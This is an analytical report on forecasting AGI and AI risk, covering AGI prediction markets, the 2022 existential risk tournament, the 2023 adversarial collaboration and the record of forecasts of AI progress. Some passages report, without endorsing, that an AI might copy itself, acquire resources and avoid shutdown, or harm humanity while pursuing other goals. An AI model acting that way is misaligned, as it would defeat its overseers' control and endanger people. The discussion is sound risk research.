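Trackers disagree about the resolution risk of the 2026 AGI contract. Orrery rated it low, having found no obvious warning signs in the contract's data. ClearMarket gave the contract a C because the rules allow several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict. ClearMarket's assessment seems better, since traders could dispute whether Brockman's statement "I do think we're there" counts. Brockman is surely an official representative of OpenAI, so a "Yes" holder could argue that it was an announcement. A "No" holder could answer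 that it was an opinion, offered without a definition or a named system.

Traders have to price these arguments in advance. Suppose they see a 5% chance of a clear announcement and a 30% chance of ambiguous remarks, and expect a quarter of ambiguous cases to settle as "Yes". The price should then be:

0.05 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.125

That is close to the actual price in June 2026, though the inputs are invented. In this example, more than half of the price reflects how voters would interpret imprecise statements.

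### Money after AGI

A "Yes" share pays out only if OpenAI has announced AGI. A trader who expects money to matter less then, because everyone is rich or disaster has struck, will pay less for "Yes" than the probability they assign to it.

Let v be the value of a dollar after AGI compared with a dollar in a world without it. At a price q, a "Yes" buyer gains 1 − q if AGI arrives and loses q if it doesn't, so the buyer breaks even when:

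p × v × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q

If the trader believes the chance of AGI is 50% but values a dollar after AGI half as much as a dollar without it, the market price q would be about 33%.

The effect is probably much smaller for announcement contracts, because a company could announce AGI without the world changing much. At a conference in late 2024, Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less". Alex Heath reported in The Verge that Altman expected the world to carry on in mostly the same way, with a long period between AGI and superintelligence. A trader who agrees would expect winnings to be about as useful after the announcement as before it.

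The bias could also run the other way, because people who fear losing their jobs to AI might value a dollar more after AGI and buy "Yes" as insurance. That would push the price above the probability they actually assign to AGI. The worry about worthless winnings applies most to long contracts tied to human extinction or explosive economic growth, which real-money exchanges seldom offer.

### What play money changes

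Manifold's users can create markets on whether AGI will arrive, rather than whether a company will announce it. The Information reported in late 2025 that traders there thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to build it first. A user called RemNi created a separate market for each coming year on whether AGI would arrive before that year. The main criterion, as Ånestrand quotes it, is that AGI "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". This is closer to the usual idea of AGI than an OpenAI announcement is, but someone eventually has to judge whether a system meets it.

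Other markets leave the definition to future users. In one, traders bet on the first year in which AGI existed, and polls of Manifold users will decide the answer. Its creator argues that nobody knows which proposed criteria people will accept, so the market should use whatever meaning they settle on. Another set of Manifold markets relies on a monthly poll about whether "weak" AGI exists, with no definition except that the system doesn't need to handle physical objects. When those markets opened, a third of respondents already said yes, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025.

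Poll-based markets avoid technical disputes about a list of tests, but they turn the forecast into a prediction of what Manifold users will say. Voters may also own shares in the market, which gives them a reason to vote for the outcome they bet on. The creator of the first market promised to ignore votes from bots or hacked accounts, but that doesn't stop real users from voting for their own bets.

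Play money also gives traders little reason to correct a bad price. On the market about OpenAI claiming AGI in 2025, one bet of 500 mana lowered the market's probability from 23% to 15%. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has much more careful criteria than any real-money contract, including expert-level performance in at least five fields and the ability to learn new tasks without retraining. It showed a 50% chance in May 2026, but only 291 mana had been traded, less than a third of the 1,000 that Manifold was offering to new users.

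Waiting is a problem for play-money traders too, since mana locked in a 2036 market can't be bet on an election next month. In a 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, a writer for Manifold acknowledged that long-term markets can be inaccurate because few people want to lock up their money for ten years, and suggested loans as one possible solution. If the site lends traders part of their stake while a bet is open, they can use it elsewhere and have less reason to avoid distant questions. Such loans are much easier to offer in a currency the site can create for free than in dollars.

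## Why did superforecasters and experts disagree in the 2022 existential risk tournament?

Market traders don't have to explain their bets, but the XPT paid people to write down their reasons and argue about them for months, so it is a much better source on why skilled forecasters disagree. The superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did, and they thought AI was about one-eighth as likely to cause human extinction by 2100. The difference in timelines explains very little of the disagreement about extinction. Most of it seems to come from different expectations about what would happen after AGI arrived, and how quickly.

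### How the tournament worked

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock later helped run the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which tried to get around both problems.

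From June to October 2022, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. Everyone forecast the main risks, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. They worked in four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
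2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these groups into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

In an interview, Karger said the organisers had set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-term questions in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said teammates also voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

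On questions about the distant future, reciprocal scoring rewarded participants only for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. The tournament's headline results mostly use participants' own forecasts, which the scoring did not directly reward.

### What they forecast about AGI

Participants forecast when an "advanced AI" would pass the tournament's four tests and how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median forecasts. The "all experts" column includes the AI experts.

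| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 (32–34 people) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
| Advanced AI, 5% and 95% dates | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 | 2029 and 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

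Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered the question about Bostrom. The median of five answers is the middle person's answer, so one person changing their mind can move it a lot. The 9% figure for 2030 is especially unreliable, since the larger group of experts gave 3%. The 2050 figure is more reliable because the larger group gave almost the same one, but that group still had at most 15 people.

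The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the middle of the century. Both groups thought that Nick Bostrom would probably have declared by 2100 that AGI exists. The AI experts' median forecast for when an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers was 2038, while the superforecasters' was 2050.

Superforecasters and experts agreed much more about the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the tournament's report as finding "little or no separation" on three questions about AI benchmark scores in 2030. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, concluded that much of the dispute was about what such scores mean. Someone who sees a high exam score as a sign of general intelligence will expect AGI soon after it, unlike someone who attributes the score to narrow training.

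### How much of the extinction gap comes from timelines

The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the human population below 5,000. It also asked about a "catastrophe" in which AI killed more than 10% of people within five years. The follow-up survey then asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the chance of extinction again. Hadshar reports both sets of medians:

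| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All tournament participants** | (88 people) | (29–30) | |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| **Participants who answered the survey** | (78) | (21–23) | |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AI extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

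(The risk forecasts list 88 superforecasters, although the tournament's official count is 80.)

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't fully explain why the groups disagreed about extinction. When both groups assume AGI by 2070, the AI experts' estimate is still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. The gap in percentage points grows from about 1.8 to 5.

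Another way to check is to give the superforecasters the AI experts' timelines and leave their other beliefs alone. Let a be the chance of AGI by 2070, r₁ the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by then, and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is:

R = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

In the follow-up survey, which defined AGI as AI that could replace human labour, the superforecasters put a at 13%. With their other answers, this gives:

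0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r₀, so r₀ ≈ 0.11%

The AI experts put a at 20%. Substituting that figure gives:

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11% ≈ 0.29%

Adopting the experts' timelines would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to about 0.29%, less than a twentieth of the way to the experts' 2%. This calculation is rough because medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities do, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Even a superforecaster who was certain of AGI by 2070 would typically have put the risk at 1%, half the experts' estimate, although the experts were far from certain that AGI would arrive by then.

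The superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to develop much more slowly after AGI than the AI experts did. When the forecast period was a century longer (the table's last row), the superforecasters tripled their estimate from 1% to 3%, while the AI experts barely raised theirs.

### The arguments they wrote down

Each team summarised its members' arguments. Many of the arguments about timelines concerned how much weight to give recent progress. One team reported that a few members expected AI to pass the tests within a decade, based on the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others pointed to a series of optimistic predictions that had failed over about 75 years of AI research.

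They also disagreed about whether larger models would be enough. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis thought that developers could reach AGI with more computing power and data, and without a new theoretical breakthrough. Sceptics had several replies:

- Earlier approaches to AI had also improved quickly and then stalled. While a trend is still rising exponentially, nobody can tell where it will flatten.
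- Models learn from data, and "most human behavior is not yet digitized".
- The last part of a problem can take most of the work. With driverless cars, one team wrote, the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the effort.
- Spending on the largest training runs was growing so fast that it would soon exceed the budgets of the biggest companies.

One team admitted that most of its members might be badly underestimating near-term progress. In its summary, the team also pointed out that, for the long-range questions, researchers had until 2100 to solve any problems that scaling didn't. The argument that current methods will stall is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt AGI by 2100 than by 2030.

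Participants also argued about whom to trust. Those with short timelines cited Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra, who had recently moved her forecast earlier. Those with long timelines pointed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 and to the poor record of AI enthusiasts generally. Some considerations could support either side. A war, for example, might halt research or start an arms race that sped it up.

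The most common objection to extinction forecasts was the practical difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people, which would mean reaching remote islands, the Sahara and uncontacted tribes. One team compared these people to raccoons, because they would pose no threat to an AI and it would have no reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. It might also invent weapons nobody has thought of, and a single careless developer could be enough to create such a system.

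The argument about remote survivors can't explain much of the gap, because it hardly applies to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' estimate for that outcome was already 5.6 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times for extinction. Most of the disagreement must have been about whether AI would turn against human interests and whether people would stop it. Some participants expected regulation to keep AI away from critical systems. Others thought companies and governments would hand control to AI because it would be much more efficient.

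### Why months of debate changed so little

Participants wrote more than five million words. According to Karger, the median estimates of AI extinction by 2100 started at 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, and ended at 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Both groups lowered their estimates rather than moving toward each other. Persuasion may have had little to do with the change, since participants were following the same news about AI.

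The timeline forecasts show a different pattern within each group. Hadshar compares the spread of the estimates, measured by their standard deviation, at the beginning and end of the tournament:

| Question | Change among superforecasters | Change among AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | −38% | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | −42% | +207% |

The superforecasters' answers moved closer together, while the AI experts' answers moved further apart, with their spread roughly tripling on the question about Bostrom. One or two unusual answers could produce an increase that large in a group of five to nine experts. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out during the tournament, which could have changed the spread even if nobody changed their mind. The narrowing among superforecasters is better evidence because it involves about 30 people, but it shows only that they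 influenced each other or responded to the same arguments.

Karger read the debates as they happened and found some excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust the opinion of "one random philosopher". Neither side made any progress. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) describes the failure to converge as the tournament's most puzzling scientific question, because participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other.

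### What the 2023 adversarial collaboration found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The organisers chose sceptics who had given very low risk estimates in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants.

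Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. They read background material and debated, online and in video calls, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

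The project found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides simply misunderstood each other. Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well but still rejected them.

It also found that expectations for the next few years explained very little of the disagreement. The organisers tested about 40 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

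The effect is so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. If it didn't, they would hardly change their estimate, and the concerned group would become a little less worried.

Many commonly discussed milestones, including AI's near-term economic effects, were even weaker cruxes. Each group expected to learn most from whether its own peers changed their minds, and much less from whether the other group's peers did. The sceptics expected to learn most if superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group expected to learn most from a change of view among researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

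These results are limited because the project tested one crux at a time, and several surprises together might change people's forecasts much more. Participants also had to predict how they would react to future evidence, which they may not be good at.

The groups' long-term forecasts were more revealing:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
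| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, mass death or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that very capable AI would exist by 2100, and they thought it had a fairly high chance of eventually going badly. But they expected humans to remain in charge for centuries, with human dominance ending 405 years later than the concerned group predicted. Some thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a coordinated decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

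In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously first.

### Which explanations hold up

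The choice of experts probably explains some of the gap in dates. An open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to apply, and many of the forum's users were already worried about AI. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and accepts that the experts may have been younger than usual and that some had ties to effective altruism. McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

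In three surveys of machine learning researchers published between 2017 and 2019, the median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2060 to 2068, well after the XPT experts' 2046. The gap is only weak evidence that the XPT's sample of experts was biased, because the surveys' target was harder to reach.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for the gap on extinction. Karger says the experts' estimates were roughly in line with earlier studies. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters told Karger they had declined because they didn't think the risks were real. Both kinds of absence would make the gap in the tournament smaller than the gap between the wider groups.

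Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical chances of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. But nuclear experts, like AI experts, put the risk from their own subject several times as high as the superforecasters did. They may know something that outsiders don't, or people who find a danger alarming may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

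McCluskey mainly complained that many superforecasters had never looked closely at AI. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to work on at least 15, which left little time for the most important disagreements. The only person McCluskey clearly persuaded had thought AI couldn't understand causality, but reconsidered after reading the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

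The 2023 project is evidence against lack of engagement as the explanation for the disagreement about extinction risk, because 80 hours of study barely changed the sceptics' estimates. However, the organisers had picked those sceptics for their extremely low estimates, so a typical superforecaster might have been easier to persuade. Lack of engagement is also still a plausible reason for the superforecasters' later AGI dates, and the project didn't test this in the same way.

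Reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause the gap between superforecasters and experts, because it gave people a reason to understand the other side and didn't reward the headline forecasts. It could have helped narrow the spread among superforecasters, who had to think about what their colleagues believed.

The five AI experts who best predicted other people's answers had a median extinction estimate of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. The 16 superforecasters who did best at this task had a median of 0.088%. If people who are good at this task are also more accurate about the distant future, these results favour the lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a low estimate had an advantage in predicting the superforecasters' answers. The superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting each other, and they are a small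 community whose members often discuss forecasts.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the two groups used base rates differently. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and superforecasters usually start from one. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the two groups gave similar answers where the past offered a clear guide, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about events with no precedent. A forecast about AGI could start from the record of failed AI predictions, the slow economic effect of earlier inventions or the fate of species that met a more intelligent one. These comparisons give very different answers, and data on past cases can't show which one is right. The tournament's short-term questions haven't settled which group was right either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's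 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

Some of the extinction gap may also come from the difficulty of estimating small probabilities. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same question, and their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers showed the same people the probabilities of various rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have picked the lowest number available, so the second figure isn't a better estimate. But if a list of examples can change an answer by a factor of 600,000, the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3% may partly reflect how people use small numbers. This problem affects the AGI dates less, because most people find it easier to compare 2046 with 2060.

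## Whose forecasts of AI progress have proved more accurate so far?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but both groups greatly underestimated it. People who thought AGI was close predicted 2025 benchmark scores well. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment have also been right so far.

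### The resolved XPT questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022, before ChatGPT, to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
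| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still thought them unlikely. The same improvements in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates their advantage.

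Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and on climate technology the experts did worse:

| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
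| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may simply have been optimistic about a technology that then advanced very quickly for three years. We can't tell which from four related questions.

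Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so participants who expected something dramatic usually lost points.

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A median can't correct a mistake that almost everyone shares, such as expecting too little from AI.

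A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared their estimates of the main risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

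One reason is that the participants' skill didn't vary much, so luck determined much of their ranking on the 38 questions, and luck won't correlate with anything. Another is that the questions covered a mixture of subjects, and a good forecast of the price of hydrogen is little evidence of good judgment about AI.

Even perfect forecasts of AI benchmarks might not settle the disagreement about extinction risk. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100, so one of them could have predicted the Olympiad result exactly and still put the risk at 0.1%.

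The lack of correlation therefore doesn't favour either side. It also concerns estimates of risk rather than AGI dates, and forecasts of those dates should depend more directly on how fast AI improves.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

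Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84.

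Metaculus calculated this score for 64 resolved questions about AI, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts. The community prediction scored 0.207. The study was a reply to a critic who had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance" based on a smaller set of questions, where the score was 0.237.

The best score a forecaster can expect depends on how uncertain the events are. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% should expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that the community's average probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than its actual 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

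The result is therefore compatible with good forecasts of hard questions, but 64 questions are too few to prove that the forecasts were good. It is still much worse than the community's 0.108 on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021, either because AI questions are unusually hard or because Metaculus users are worse at forecasting them.

The Metaculus community did better on 88 questions with numbers or dates as answers. Metaculus scored these by treating each probability curve as many yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below x?") and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve. It had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

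The study was done before Metaculus retired its "Metaculus prediction", so it doesn't cover the progress of the last two years. Its questions ranged from export bans to the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus acknowledges that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one question. The questions had all resolved within the few years that Metaculus had existed, unlike a forecast of AGI several decades ahead.

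### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test. The first three surveys of the panel, known as LEAP, collected forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question in mid-2025 was about the best score any AI would reach on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The best score at the time was 19%.

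| Deadline | Public's median | Experts' median | Experts' upper quartile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 41% | About 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The upper quartile here is the score that the median expert thought AI had a one-in-four chance of exceeding. Superforecasters made similar forecasts. Outcomes should reach the upper quartile about a quarter of the time, so the 2025 result wasn't a bad miss. But by September 2026 AI had passed the upper quartile for 2030, more than four years early.

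Panelists explained their forecasts in writing. Among those with low forecasts, one mathematician doubted that language models could ever "excel at complex math", saying that advanced work needs a creativity that linguistic patterns don't supply. Others thought that good training data would run short or that companies would lose interest in mathematics. Panelists with high forecasts often just pointed out that scores on earlier benchmarks had risen from low to high within about three years. As in the XPT, extending a trend produced more accurate forecasts than looking for reasons why it would stop.

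A small play-money market did better than the panel. In July 2025, traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at about 57%. But traders could be too cautious as well. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* put the chance at only 45%, five months or less before AI scored 94%.

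LEAP's forecasts for unsolved mathematics were even less accurate. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026.

The coding forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, and that the four leading earlier models had solved three different ones between them. Ability therefore improved less than the scores suggest, but a model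 still reached 33% five years earlier than the median expert expected.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon an AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

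Specialists who follow these trends closely have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50% success, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, so Cotra was already predicting faster progress than the trend. A month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast had been too low.

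Company revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (the current monthly rate times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd puts it at $100 billion by July, above the forecast with five months left. The exact margin is less reliable because the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI records only its own share, while Anthropic records the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*.

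### Todd's scorecard

In his October 2026 review, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI researchers and other experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted an event within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

The largest error Todd found was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium problem in about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

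Todd also graded his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and the two misses were both much too slow. He gives two reasons for his errors:

- AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.
- He treated progress on benchmarks as adding points. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and an equal amount of further progress takes a model from 10% to about 20%, not to 12%.

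Todd forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He describes these forecasts as more bullish than most, but that is true only of the one for 2030. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to reach 31% a year sooner than Todd expected it to reach 32%.

His scorecard is informal. It mostly compares central forecasts with outcomes, and he chose which forecasts to include. It doesn't score every group on the same questions with a proper scoring rule. Several of the measures also rise together when models improve, so ten underestimates may all result from the same mistake.

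Grading in October also favours Todd's conclusion, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. A forecast is already too low once AI passes the predicted score, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by December, which he thinks may be too high, was still open. This bias can't account for misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI passed the 2030 forecast in 2026, but it could make the overall pattern look more uniform than it is.

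### Forecasts that were about right or too bullish

Some people predicted AI progress in 2025 quite accurately. Around the beginning of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
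|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
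| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents who came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X forecast FrontierMath more accurately than LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later. Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were typical only of people who follow AI closely and think it may go badly.

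Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure; the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed two- to threefold annual growth, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. A forecast from August 2025, when more than half of the year's growth was already visible, was much closer. The 13 people forecasting on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) expected $29.9 billion.

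Epoch AI cites investor reports that OpenAI was budgeting for sales growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic for four times or less. Todd found the companies' executives slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities, but they seem to have underestimated their own sales.

The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so they had expected some delay. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38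 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

It also overestimated progress on some benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo did worst against other forecasters on RE-Bench, where he predicted faster progress than occurred.

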